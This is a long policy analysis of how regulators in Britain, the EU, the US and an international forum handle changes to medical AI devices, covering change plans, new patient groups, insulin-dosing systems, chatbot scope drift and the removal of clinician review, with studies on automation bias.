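The AI Airlock is a programme in which the MHRA works with developers to find out how existing rules apply to their products. Its pilot, which began in 2024, tested four technologies. The second phase ran from April 2025 to March 2026 and took seven products from 51 applications:

- Tortus, which writes notes from recorded consultations
- Numan's conversational and monitoring system for weight loss
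- Safe Summarisation, an NHS England tool that summarises patient records
- Eye2Gene, which looks for inherited eye disease in retinal scans
- DeepX, which sorts skin lesions by suspicion of cancer
- PANProfiler and Octopath, which examine tissue slides for cancer

The MHRA tested Tortus, Safe Summarisation and PANProfiler in more than one environment. The other four took part only in simulations, which means much of the evidence on them is the opinion of invited experts.

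PANProfiler was the simplest case of a retrained version. Its maker compared version 1.0 with version 1.1, which used better-checked data and an improved model. Performance rose, while the intended purpose, decision logic and risk class stayed the same. Existing rules could in principle cover this update, but the maker could not tell clearly from the guidance whether it was significant. A maker facing this uncertainty may send every small improvement for full review or release an important change with too little scrutiny. The draft regulations would not help PANProfiler because it is one of the laboratory tests they exclude.

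The MHRA concluded that the type of technical change does not by itself determine whether a change is significant. For instance, if DeepX's maker removed the step in which a clinician confirms the result, the risk would change even if the model stayed the same. The MHRA recommended that any assessment start with the system's intended purpose and then consider factors such as its clinical role, users and autonomy. This approach is sensible, but it does not give makers a threshold for a significant change, and the MHRA's main recommendation was that the agency itself should write clearer guidance.

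Safe Summarisation uses a large language model and had the most detailed change plan. The plan covered new instructions to the model, new reference data, changes to the monitoring and a new foundation model. The developers would monitor measures such as the rate of invented content during normal use, and would block any planned change that failed on them. But according to MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshop*, experts at a February 2026 workshop thought that switching to another version of a foundation model would fall outside a plan in most cases. They were more willing to allow small changes to the instructions. They also wanted plans to track the combined effect of many small updates, but could not say how much change should trigger a reassessment.

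The Tortus results show that a system can also exceed its intended purpose without a new release. The software went beyond its purpose in about 39% of real notes with no active safeguards, and in 20% with safeguards. Yet a safeguard against users who try to manipulate the software made no significant difference in real use, although it had worked well in a virtual test, because real users weren't trying to manipulate it. The two findings are hard to reconcile, and 20% is still a lot. A change plan limits what the maker may alter, so it would not catch this kind of widening unless someone also monitored the outputs.

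### The international forum's guidance

The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a voluntary group of national regulators, published *Essential Principles and Content of Predetermined Change Control Plans* in August 2026. The guidance covers all medical device software, with or without AI. Like FDA, it defines a plan by three parts (the changes, the method for making and testing them, and their likely effects) and limits it to changes within the original intended use.

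The guidance has five principles. A plan should be limited to specific changes, based on risk, and supported by evidence. The maker should tell users how the software performs before and after each change, and manage the plan over the product's whole life. One suggestion is to submit a plan with the first change to a device, instead of with the original application, so that preparing the plan does not delay the launch.

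The IMDRF leaves most of the difficult decisions to each country. Its guidance creates no legal duties and does not list acceptable changes. National regulators decide whether to accept plans at all, whether a maker may tailor versions to different hospitals, and whether small revisions to a plan need new permission. They also decide which changes need permission, which determines what a plan is useful for.

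The IMDRF guidance suggests that a plan might use newer data to expand "the subset of an existing patient population", provided the change stays within the original intended use. This shared limit can differ between countries. In European and British practice, the intended purpose normally specifies the patients, whereas in the United States the indication does this and the intended use can be broader. The IMDRF's wording could therefore allow a US plan to add patients outside the indication, which FDA's own guidance generally advises against.

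### A chest X-ray tool extended to children

Suppose a company sells software that marks possible pneumonia on adults' chest X-rays for a radiologist to check. It retrains the model on children's X-rays and wants to sell the new version for patients of all ages. Good results in adults are weak evidence of its accuracy in infants, whose large thymus (a gland in the upper chest) can look like disease on an X-ray.

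In the United States, children fall outside the tool's indication, so the company would generally need a new submission to add them, perhaps a 510(k), even if it had a change plan. In the EU, adding children would change the tool's intended purpose, and the company's notified body would have to assess the evidence in children. If the company made the change after August 2028 and the AI Act's duties then applied to devices, the change would probably also be a substantial modification under the Act.

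In Britain, the workshop experts agreed that extending a device's use from adults to children would probably be a significant change that needed reassessment, though this is not MHRA policy. But no Approved Body would reassess a class I device, because its maker declares that it meets the rules. The commission found that many AI products enter the market this way, according to HTN. If the company could justify class I by arguing that its tool only helps a radiologist and does not itself diagnose, it might extend the tool to children without outside review. The EU's stricter classification of software would prevent this.

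The rules differ more when the original permission already covers children and the company retrains the model only to make it more accurate for them.

| | United States | European Union | Great Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | FDA | Notified body | Approved Body, or nobody for class I |
| Extending an adult tool to children | New submission | New assessment by the notified body | Probably reassessment, except in class I |
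| Retraining for children already covered | No new submission if an authorised plan includes it | Exempt from the AI Act's test if planned, but the notified body may still need to assess it | Decided case by case; under the draft rules, an approved plan could cover it |

A broad intended purpose can make these two changes hard to tell apart. If the company had written "all patients" but tested the tool only on adults, adding children would not change the stated purpose. The workshop experts disagreed about whether a plan could cover new patients in such a case.

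## New conditions and new patient groups

Adding heart failure to the dosing tool's indication would normally fall outside any change plan, so the company would need a new application. FDA would then have to decide how much a good record in high blood pressure proves about heart failure. Makers of automated insulin pumps have repeatedly asked FDA for similar expansions since 2016, first to younger children and then to type 2 diabetes.

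### When a new indication creates a new intended use

FDA describes two ways in which a new indication can raise different questions of safety or effectiveness, and so create a new intended use. The new use may introduce a hazard that did not arise with the predicate. For example, infection becomes a hazard when surgeons take a device meant for external injuries and start using it inside a body cavity. Or the new use may make a known hazard much more common or severe. Extending the dosing tool to heart failure could do this, because the tool would raise doses in patients whose blood pressure was already normal, and more of them would probably become dizzy and fall.

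FDA's *General/Specific Intended Use* (1998) lists seven factors for deciding whether a specific use belongs within a more general one. FDA considers whether the specific use adds risks, has a much greater effect on public health, and has support in existing medical knowledge. It also considers whether the old measure of success still applies, whether the device is a doctor's tool or the treatment itself, whether the use depends on an additional product, and whether design changes have made the device less suitable for its other uses. FDA declined to turn these factors into a formula, so its past decisions are more informative than the list.

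The maker of a test for *H. pylori*, a stomach bacterium that causes ulcers, wanted to name children in its indication. FDA accepted this as the same intended use because doctors already knew a lot about how the test performed at different ages and nothing suggested a different risk. A blood test for Factor VII, a clotting protein, was originally for people with a rare deficiency. Its maker proposed using it to predict strokes, and FDA decided this was a new intended use. The measurement was the same, but doctors would now test large numbers of adults without symptoms, and a high result could lead to invasive investigations.

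A narrower claim can also carry greater risk to patients. FDA had cleared ultrasound scanners for examining soft tissue in general. When a maker claimed that its scanner could help distinguish benign from malignant breast lesions, FDA treated this as a new intended use, because a false negative could lead a woman to postpone a biopsy.

Such refusals are uncommon. FDA reported in 2014 that only about 10% of its findings that a device was not equivalent to its predicate involved a new intended use. This could mean the test is lenient, but makers may also avoid submitting claims they expect FDA to reject.

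### Using another predicate, or creating a new type of device

A company whose new indication falls outside its own device's intended use can look for a different predicate. If a competitor already sold a dosing tool for heart failure, the company could compare its tool with that one. Makers can also cite more than one predicate when the devices share an intended use. In FDA's example, a maker that wants to sell a plate for fractures in both the middle and the ends of long bones cites two existing plates, one for each type of fracture.

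Without a suitable predicate, the company would have to create a new type of device through De Novo classification, or seek premarket approval.

A company can use some evidence from an earlier product even when that product cannot be the predicate. FDA calls such a product a reference device. In one example, a company makes a knee implant with a coating already used on hip implants. It must show equivalence to another knee implant, but it can test the coating by the methods used for the hip implant, because the coating touches the body for a similar time in both and needs similar mechanical tests. FDA warns that a coating from a very different kind of implant, such as one for the heart, may not be a suitable reference.

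### How automated insulin delivery reached new patients

People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, while people with type 2 still make some but respond to it poorly. An automated insulin system has a glucose sensor under the skin, a pump, and software that adjusts the dose as glucose readings change. Its control algorithm is simpler than most medical AI, but it acts without anyone approving each dose, and too much insulin can cause seizures, unconsciousness and, rarely, death. These systems were therefore highly autonomous from the start, and FDA's later decisions mainly widened the range of patients who could use them.

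The dates for Medtronic's MiniMed systems come from FDA's 2025 *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data* for the type 2 extension and its 2023 *Summary* for the 780G's first approval. The early history of Insulet's Omnipod 5 comes from AJMC's *Insulet's Omnipod 5 Cleared by FDA* (2022) and The Hospitalist.

| System | Date | Patients added |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMed 670G | September 2016 | Type 1, age 14 and over (first approval) |
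| MiniMed 670G | June 2018 | Type 1, ages 7 to 13 |
| MiniMed 770G | August 2020 | Type 1, ages 2 to 6 |
| MiniMed 780G | April 2023 | None: a new system for type 1, age 7 and over |
| MiniMed 780G | August 2025 | Type 2, age 18 and over |
| Omnipod 5 | January 2022 | Type 1, age 6 and over (first clearance) |
| Omnipod 5 | August 2022 | Type 1, ages 2 to 5 |
| Omnipod 5 | August 2024 | Type 2, age 18 and over |

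A third company, Tandem, had finished enrolling patients in a trial of its Control-IQ software for type 2 diabetes by the time the FDA cleared Omnipod 5 for that condition in 2024, according to Drug Delivery Business News' *FDA clears Insulet Omnipod 5 for type 2 diabetes*.

For the 2018 extension, Medtronic studied 105 children aged 7 to 13, who used the 670G at home for three months after a two-week run-in. Medtronic's *New Pediatric At-Home Study of MiniMed 670G System Demonstrates Positive Results* (2018) reports that the system can increase time in the desired glucose range and that 97% of participants chose to keep using it. That choice is probably better evidence of convenience than of safety, but parents would be unlikely to keep a system that often caused dangerously low blood glucose.

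Insulet's type 2 diabetes study followed 289 adults for 13 weeks and compared their results with their own earlier results. FDA found better glucose control in all demographic groups and no serious adverse events related to the software. HbA1c, a blood test that reflects average glucose over about three months, fell by 0.8 percentage points overall and by 2.1 in people who started at 9% or higher, according to AJMC (2024). Participants spent 4.8 more hours a day in the target range, with no increase in low readings. However, the study had no separate comparison group, and people with unusually high readings tend to improve somewhat even without a new treatment, so the 2.1-point fall probably overstates the benefit.

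Medtronic ran its type 2 study in two phases, each with about three months of automated dosing. In the first, 95 adults used the 780G. Their HbA1c fell by 0.71 points, and their time in the target range rose from 72% to 78%. Medtronic then changed the algorithm and the sensor and studied 302 people, 66 of whom had taken part in the first phase. Among the 236 new participants, HbA1c fell by 0.7 points and time in range rose from 76% to 84%. FDA reported two cases of severe low blood sugar in the second phase, but no serious adverse events related to the device in either phase.

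Medtronic's system needed a supplement to its premarket approval, while Insulet's software went through the 510(k) route, but both companies ran a new clinical study of about three months with no separate comparison group. The legal category affected the clinical evidence less than one might expect from the rules.

### What Medtronic reused, and where FDA extrapolated

For type 2 diabetes, Medtronic did not have to repeat its tests of the pump hardware, which was identical to the 770G's, or of the glucose meter, the sensors and the device that inserts them. FDA also drew on evidence from a much older pump, the 530G, that stopping insulin for two hours was unlikely to cause ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood. Medtronic did retest the complete system and its software, and ran usability studies and a clinical study in adults with type 2 diabetes. This division is sensible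 because the type of diabetes may affect how a patient responds to insulin but does not affect how the pump's motor works.

The new indication was still broader than the study population. Medtronic excluded people with an HbA1c of 10% or more, people on dialysis and anyone with a serious heart problem in the previous year. The second phase also generally excluded people with older heart problems. FDA approved the system for adults with type 2 diabetes who need insulin, without these exclusions. Heart disease is common among people with type 2 diabetes at about 60, the participants' average age, so many future users will differ from those in the study.

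FDA was stricter about which insulins the pump could use. In December 2025, Medtronic needed another supplement before patients could use two more, Fiasp and Lyumjev. FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data* (2025) for that change lists only type 1 diabetes in the indication, although FDA had approved the 780G for type 2 less than four months earlier.

### UpDoc: conversation around a fixed protocol

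UpDoc is an app that tells adults with type 2 diabetes how much insulin to take, within a plan that a health professional has set. FDA cleared it on 23 December 2025 and lists it as a drug dose calculator (*510(k) Premarket Notification*, 2025). The professional uses a web portal to choose the insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the glucose targets and the rule for adjusting the dose. The patient reports readings, meals and symptoms by voice or text, and the app applies the rule and gives an instruction.

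According to *The FDA Cleared Its First Patient-Facing LLM*, by the law firm Steptoe, the company describes UpDoc as the first FDA-cleared medical software with "patient-facing large language models". The language model handles the conversation and a fixed algorithm calculates the dose. *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed*, by the medical device consultancy Innolitics, cites a patent that describes the same division. But FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* mentions only a "Conversation Service", not a language model. That may explain why MedTech Dive later reported that no medical device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way.

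FDA cleared UpDoc for prescription use by adults with type 2 diabetes, at home or in healthcare settings. The clearance excludes people with type 1. The app may help patients with low or high blood sugar only in non-emergencies and under their healthcare professional's safety protocols. It may not devise its own treatment plan, and its instructions must be based on the professional's plan.

UpDoc's predicate was d-Nav, an earlier insulin system with the same intended use, users and settings. The summary lists clinical studies as "not applicable". FDA relied on software documentation and on usability studies with patients and clinicians. This is reasonable for the dose calculation, since a fixed rule gives the same answer however the patient enters the number. But the conversation is a new source of error. If a patient says "one fifteen" and the app records 150, the rule will calculate the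 dose for a reading of 150 instead of 115.

UpDoc's change plan allows the company to add newly approved insulins, raise the maximum dose that a professional can configure, and support calculations based on the carbohydrates in a meal without a new submission. (FDA's summary refers to six categories of change but lists five.) Every change must keep the dose calculation deterministic, meaning that the same inputs always produce the same dose, and must not alter the core clinical decisions.

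Medtronic needed FDA's approval to add two insulins, but UpDoc can add new ones under its plan. The difference is partly justified, because Medtronic's pump delivers insulin by itself, whereas UpDoc's patients have to act on each instruction. The plan also groups new languages, such as Spanish and Mandarin, with icons and screen layouts. This is harder to justify, because in an app that works through conversation, a new language brings in patients whose speech the company may never have tested. The plan requires usability evaluations in proportion to risk, but FDA's summary gives no separate accuracy standard for each language.

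### Does success in one use support the next?

A company seeking a wider indication will usually cite its system's record. It will argue that the new task is like the old one, the new patients are like the old ones, the system will make the same kinds of error, and each error will do about as much harm. If all four premises hold, the old results are good evidence for the new use.

The task changes least between type 1 and type 2 diabetes, because the software still varies insulin to keep glucose within a range. But average daily insulin rose from 77 to 88 units in the first phase of the MiniMed study, while AJMC reports that Omnipod users needed less insulin than before. The two groups may have differed to begin with, but the contrast suggests that one company's success in type 2 is weak evidence of how another's software will dose the same patients. The dosing tool's task would not carry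 over to heart failure at all, because its goal would be the wrong one.

The assumption that patients are alike did not hold for young children using the MiniMed 670G. Before FDA extended the system to ages 7 to 13, Medtronic had evaluated it for younger children and found that it might not be safe for them. The boxed warning in FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data* for that extension attributes the risk to the system's design and young children's daily insulin requirements. The system needed at least eight units of insulin a day to operate safely, but a 12 kg toddler who needs 0.6 units per kilogram uses only about seven units a day. Even a large trial in teenagers could not have revealed this problem, because teenagers generally need far more than eight units.

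Two years later, FDA approved the 770G for children as young as two, although it differed from the 670G only in its Bluetooth connection. The age limit had probably been a rough substitute for insulin requirement, since some children under seven need more than eight units. The next model, the 780G, is again only for people aged seven and over, and it still has the eight-unit minimum. Unlike the 670G, it can also give extra correction doses automatically, so the 770G's record in toddlers would not cover all of the 780G's functions.

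Many of the errors are the same in both types of diabetes. For example, an inaccurate sensor can lead to too much insulin if it reads high, or too little if it reads low. This premise applies less well to UpDoc, because d-Nav's record cannot be used to estimate how often a language model will misunderstand a patient.

The harm an error causes can change even when the error rate does not. Missing one abnormality in 50 on an ultrasound scan may be acceptable in a general examination of soft tissue, but not when the result decides whether a woman has a biopsy. An error that lowers blood sugar may be more dangerous for a two-year-old, who may be unable to tell anyone, than for a teenager, who can often feel the drop and eat something.

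The argument correctly predicted the type 2 results, at least over three months in the people studied. But it would also have seemed plausible for the 670G in children under seven. A regulator can reasonably use the argument to decide which tests to skip, but it is a poor reason to skip testing in the new patients.

### Off-label use

Patients sometimes use a device before regulators widen its indication to cover them. In the United States, doctors may generally prescribe a device for a use outside its indication, which is called off-label use. Insulet cites insurance claims paid during 2023 for Omnipod 5 pods for patients with a type 2 diabetes diagnosis, months before FDA cleared that use, though some of these could be coding errors. In the first phase of Medtronic's type 2 study, seven of the 95 participants were already using an automated insulin system when they joined, probably also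 off-label.

These patients may well have benefited, given the later trial results. But nobody has to record their outcomes systematically, and doctors are more likely to publish successes than failures. Off-label use can still help widen the official indication, because existing medical knowledge is one of FDA's seven factors. FDA observed in 1998 that once a use becomes routine, makers and doctors want it on the label because of liability and payment.

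FDA normally judges a 510(k) device's intended use from its proposed labelling, so a maker could omit a risky use that it expects doctors to adopt. FDA's *Determination of Intended Use for 510(k) Devices* sets out how staff handle this. If an unlisted use is reasonably likely and could cause harm, FDA can clear the device with limitations. Unlike a scalpel, software can also be designed to prevent some unlisted uses. The dosing tool could propose a dose only after the doctor confirms that the patient is not pregnant.

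### Conversations that move beyond the stated use

The use of a conversational system can widen during a single exchange, without the maker or a doctor deciding to widen it. Suppose someone asks a general-purpose chatbot what long-acting insulin does, then asks why glucose is often high in the morning, and then mentions taking 12 units and waking at 180 mg/dL. If the chatbot replies that people in this position often move to 14 units, it has in effect proposed a dose, though each answer was only slightly more specific than the one before.

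In its August 2026 discussion paper on generative AI, FDA raised the concern that a conversation may begin with general information and become increasingly directive, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) explains that an answer can direct action without words such as "recommend" or "should". In FDA's view, adding "talk to your doctor" does not make an answer less directive, according to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026).

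FDA suggests testing whether a system stays within its scope over realistic multi-turn conversations, including some where users try to manipulate it. Testing single questions would miss the problem in the insulin example, because the first two answers are harmless and the third depends on what came before. Under FDA's proposal, excessive refusal would also count as a failure. This matters for an app like UpDoc, whose patients may need to talk about symptoms of low blood sugar that a very cautious system would refuse to discuss.

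Doctors could also use a conversational device outside its validated settings. According to Mondaq, FDA's advisers called this "scope creep" when discussing a hypothetical language model for treating depression. The AI Airlock's results for the note-writing software Tortus show that the risk extends beyond chatbots.

A scope test only works for a product with a stated scope, and a general-purpose chatbot may have no stated medical scope. Covington points out that FDA's paper doesn't settle which generative AI functions are medical devices. The maker of a general chatbot that improvises a dose may be able to argue that it never intended any medical use, even though UpDoc's maker needed clearance to apply a doctor's fixed rule.

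## Removing the clinician's approval

A medical AI system's autonomy depends on who must act before its output takes effect. A MiniMed pump delivers insulin by itself, while a dose suggested by a chatbot has no effect until the patient injects it.

The company behind the dosing tool could choose among four arrangements. A doctor might have to approve each dose before it goes to the pharmacy. The dose might go through unless a doctor objects within a day. It might go through at once, with a doctor reviewing a sample of doses later. Or no doctor might review the doses at all. Utah's pilot of AI prescription renewals reduces physicians' review in roughly this way. If a busy doctor never opens the message about a dose, the dose is blocked under the first arrangement but goes through under the second.

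### Autonomy, accuracy and severity of harm

A system's autonomy is separate from its error rate and from the harm its errors do. Suppose a share *e* of its outputs are wrong, a reviewer catches a share *c* of those errors, and each error that reaches a patient does harm *s* on average. The expected harm per output is then *e* × (1 − *c*) × *s*. Removing the reviewer sets *c* to zero but leaves *e* and *s* unchanged.

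This assumes that reviewers never replace a correct output with a wrong one, but they sometimes do. If they do this to a share *r* of correct outputs, and all errors are equally harmful, review reduces harm only when *e* × *c* is greater than (1 − *e*) × *r*. Suppose the dosing tool is wrong 1% of the time and doctors catch half its errors. Review then reduces harm only if doctors replace fewer than about one in 200 correct doses with a wrong one. If the tool's error rate drops to 0.1%, the limit falls to about one in 2,000. Reviewers contribute less as a tool gets more accurate, unless the errors they catch are the dangerous ones.

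### FDA's two-axis framework

In its August 2026 discussion paper, FDA outlined a way to grade the risk of generative AI functions by the activity the software performs and the consequence of relying on a wrong output, which ranges from limited to severe. *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes the four levels of activity and gives examples.

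| Level of activity | Who must act | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Non-directive information | The user decides what to do | A risk score for future heart disease or stroke |
| Action-directing information | The user carries out the action | A strongly worded recommendation to seek emergency care |
| Supervised action | The system acts and a clinician oversees it | A prescription issued under a clinician's supervision |
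| Fully autonomous action | Nobody | Antibiotics prescribed for confirmed strep throat |

Actions generally carry more risk than information, but the second axis can change that order. FDA ranks prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat as less risky than starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke, even when supervision is similar. With strep, a test has confirmed the diagnosis and doctors know the usual antibiotics well, although an allergic reaction can be serious. Clot-dissolving drugs cause bleeding in the brain in a few per cent of stroke patients even when doctors use them correctly, and they can kill a patient whose stroke was caused by a bleed. Failing to treat is also dangerous, because brain tissue dies while the patient waits.

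Some information also ranks high on FDA's grid. According to Innolitics, advice on whether chest pain needs emergency care or how to adjust long-acting insulin ranks high, while advice about hydrocortisone for poison ivy ranks low. FDA may also move measurements and laboratory tests up the consequences axis, since users often can't check them.

The activity axis does not quite measure the loss of a clinician's approval. UpDoc's insulin instructions would probably count as action-directing information, because the patient has to carry them out. A prescription supervised by a doctor would rank higher, even though a professional checks it and none checks UpDoc's individual instructions. FDA could correct for this on the other axis. It is considering whether functions for patients are riskier because patients may be less able to judge an output, according to Arnold & Porter, and it raises a similar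 question about tools for generalists rather than specialists.

FDA Law Blog compares the axes to the probability and severity of harm, the two quantities in ISO 14971, the international standard for managing device risk. On this reading, harm becomes more likely as oversight decreases. That holds for a single system but not between systems, because an accurate autonomous system can be less likely to hurt anyone than an inaccurate system whose reviewers rarely check its output closely.

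The paper sets no policy. On the web page that introduces it, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, FDA also leaves open whether it would need new legal powers. Covington thinks formal policy could be months or years away.

### Objections to the framework

FDA received more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce supported the two axes in principle, but complained that FDA had given no consistent basis for placing a device on either one. It asked for objective criteria and worked examples because companies might describe similar products differently. The complaint is fair, especially for the border between non-directive and action-directing information, which FDA itself describes as a continuum. One solution would be to test how users respond to a device's output. For example, an output would count as action-directing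 if nine in ten test users followed it without seeking another opinion, however the company worded it.

The Chamber also feared sharp boundaries, where a small difference in how a company describes its device leads to a much heavier burden. Companies would then design their devices to avoid the heavier burden instead of to reduce risk. The dosing company, for example, might add a button that approves 200 doses at once and describe its device as supervised. Smaller increases in burden between levels would reduce this temptation, but FDA would still need evidence that the supervisors reject bad doses. FDA has not yet set any boundaries. Covington points out that the agency has not specified what evidence it would expect in each region of the grid, or how the grid relates to the three device classes.

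The Chamber wants the grid to guide evidence and risk controls without becoming an unofficial classification system, because existing law already determines a device's class and its route to market. The Chamber is right about the law, but in practice FDA could hardly ignore whether a doctor checks the output when deciding if special controls are enough.

The Chamber urged FDA not to presume that tools for patients carry a higher risk. It contrasted a tool that gathers information for a future appointment with one that recommends an immediate change of medication. These do carry different risks, but the first is safe only if the appointment takes place, and a patient reassured by the tool may cancel it.

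Healthcare providers were more concerned with who is responsible for a wrong output. Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that provider groups asked FDA to hold technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of these devices. The groups argue that these companies are best equipped to evaluate the devices. This argument is strong for a device's overall performance, because a doctor who sees 300 outputs a year cannot detect an error rate of one in 1,000. It is weaker for a single patient, because the doctor may know something about that patient that the company does not. The groups' members also stand to gain if someone else pays for mistakes.

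The AMA, the largest association of US doctors, adopted a policy in June 2026 that AI should be an assistive tool under physicians' oversight and not an autonomous decision-maker. If regulators accepted this position in full and also made somebody other than the doctor liable for the AI's outputs, doctors would have less reason to read those outputs carefully before approving them.

Some arrangements fall between requiring a clinician's approval and removing it entirely. Zabolotnii, Holinko and Antonenko (2026) argue in *From Black-Box Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI* that a system should earn autonomy in three steps. It first only flags problems, then makes recommendations that people review, and eventually acts by itself in a few clearly defined cases under continued supervision. Some imaging departments have already tried removing part of the human work.

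### Chest X-rays that no radiologist reads

ChestLink, from the Lithuanian company Oxipit, writes the final report on a chest X-ray without a radiologist, but only when it rates the X-ray as normal with high confidence. It sends all other X-rays to a radiologist. The software received European certification in 2022. Oxipit planned for each hospital to start with an audit of old X-rays, then have people check the software's reports, and finally let it report alone.

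*Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI* (Plesner et al., 2023) tested ChestLink on X-rays from 1,529 patients at four Danish hospitals. Specialist radiologists judged 1,100 of these abnormal. ChestLink flagged 1,090 of the abnormal X-rays (99.1%), including 616 of the 617 with critical findings. The hospitals' original reports had identified only about 72% of the abnormal X-rays and 93.5% of the critical ones. The true difference in detection is probably smaller, since radiologists often leave minor or long-standing findings out of a report.

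ChestLink achieved this by clearing very few X-rays. It cleared only 120 of the 429 normal ones, or 7.8% of the whole sample, and wrongly cleared ten abnormal ones. Of the 130 reports it would have issued alone, about one in 13 would have been wrong, although only one would have missed a critical finding. These proportions depend heavily on how many patients have normal X-rays. In a clinic where 80% of X-rays were normal, the same detection rates would let ChestLink report about 23% of all X-rays alone, and about one in 125 of those reports would be wrong.

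The study used old X-rays, so it can't show whether the missed findings would have delayed anyone's treatment. ChestLink also selects its own easy cases, and the only conclusion it can reach by itself is that nothing is wrong. The doctor who ordered the X-ray still sees the patient and can question a normal report that doesn't fit the symptoms. This evidence doesn't show how safely software would handle the difficult X-rays or choose a treatment.

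The number of errors can also be a poor guide to how serious they are. In *Using AI to Identify Unremarkable Chest Radiographs for Automatic Reporting*, Plesner and colleagues (2024) tested a different product and found that its mistakes were, on average, more clinically serious than those in radiologists' reports.

### Mammograms that one radiologist reads instead of two

In many European screening programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram. A Swedish trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to this method or to screening supported by AI. In the AI group, the software gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read the scans that scored 10, and one read the rest. The radiologists could see the score, and the software marked suspicious areas on the higher-scoring scans.

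In the MASAI study, AI-supported mammography screening needed 44% fewer readings than standard double reading without AI. Gommers and colleagues published the full results in January 2026, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading without AI in the MASAI study*. Screening detected 80.5% of cancers in the AI group and 73.8% in the standard group, with no increase in false alarms.

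The trial's main measure was interval cancer, which is cancer diagnosed between screenings. There were 1.55 cases per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the other group, or 12% fewer with AI. The confidence interval ran from 35% fewer cases to 18% more, so the trial did not establish that AI reduces interval cancers. It did narrowly rule out an increase of more than 20%, which was its aim.

The trial supports dropping the second reader for lower-scoring scans when the first reader has the software's help, which would substantially reduce the reading work. It can't show what would happen with no reader, because at least one radiologist read every scan and the score determined only whether a second one did too. The trial also can't separate the effect of fewer double readings from that of the software's marks, which may have helped radiologists find cancers they would otherwise have missed.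 The radiologists were fairly experienced, so a programme with newer staff might do worse.

### How often reviewers catch wrong advice

Companies and regulators often present human review as the main safeguard against a system's errors. Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, tested this safeguard by asking 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was correct, radiologists at every level of experience chose the right category about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, inexperienced radiologists were right only 20% of the time, moderately experienced ones 25%, and very experienced ones 45%.

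If these figures are treated as values of *c*, removing the inexperienced reviewers would increase the number of uncaught wrong ratings by about a quarter, and removing the very experienced ones would increase it by more than 80%.

Training does not solve the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) describes a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in the use of AI. One group received correct advice from a chatbot on six cases, and the other received advice with deliberate errors in three of the six. The first group scored 85% for diagnostic reasoning and the second 73%.

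Explanations may not help much either. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour and colleagues (2023) gave 457 clinicians descriptions of patients with acute breathing failure. The clinicians' accuracy was 73% without AI and fell by 11.3 percentage points when they saw predictions from a deliberately biased model. When they also saw images showing which parts of the X-ray had influenced the model, accuracy still fell by 9.1 points. US law exempts some software from device regulation partly because professionals can review the basis for its recommendations, and this result casts some doubt on that reasoning. A written explanation might work better than a highlighted image, but it could also make a wrong answer more convincing.

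Checking every output thoroughly would catch more errors, but it takes time. Zabolotnii and colleagues cite research showing that doctors must still spend considerable time verifying AI-written reports, even good ones, because they remain accountable for them. A hospital that bought the software to save time will be tempted to accept quicker, less thorough checks.

These experiments involved no real patients, and the advice was wrong far more often than an authorised product's advice should be. Reviewers may be more careful when a patient could be hurt, or less careful after 500 correct outputs in a row. The second seems at least as likely, and few such studies last long enough to test it.

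People can also fail to benefit from good advice. Goh and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 50 doctors difficult cases. Those with access to GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it 74%, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The doctors used the model as a reference rather than approving its answers, so this is only indirect evidence about *r*, but it gives some reason to doubt that adding a doctor always improves the result.

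Someone has to measure how much safer a human reviewer makes a system. A regulator could require the company to slip known errors into test sessions and count how many the reviewers catch and how many correct outputs they make wrong. FDA's wider proposals include competence tests for the software. According to Digital Health Insights, the agency may also judge some devices by the combined performance of clinician and device, and others by how the device performs in a fully autonomous workflow. Before a company removes its reviewers, it is more useful to compare the tool alone with the tool plus those reviewers than with an unaided doctor, because beating the doctor would not show that removing the reviewers was safe.

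### What is lost without the reviewer

A reviewer catches some errors that no improvement to the model would prevent. Suppose a patient stopped taking lisinopril months ago because of a cough but never told the clinic. The dosing tool reads a high blood pressure and a current prescription, and proposes doubling the dose. A doctor who asks whether the patient is taking the pills learns that the drug has not failed. Retraining on more records won't help, because the records don't show that the patient stopped. The company could have the tool ask the same question, but only if it had anticipated the problem.

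When doctors stop reviewing doses, the company also loses a source of information. Each time a doctor rejects a dose, the company gets a dated record of a possible error, often with a reason. Without review, it no longer gets these records, even if the errors continue. Patients will report some of the harm, but they are unlikely to notice a dose that is slightly too low and raises their risk of a stroke years later.

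Reinstating the clinician's approval may not restore the old level of protection. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied Polish clinics that had started using AI to help find adenomas, growths that can become cancer. In colonoscopies done without the AI, doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of patients before its introduction and 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, and a heavier workload may explain part of the fall. These doctors kept performing colonoscopies throughout, whereas a doctor whose approval is no longer needed may stop making the decision altogether.

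## How much evidence a wider use needs

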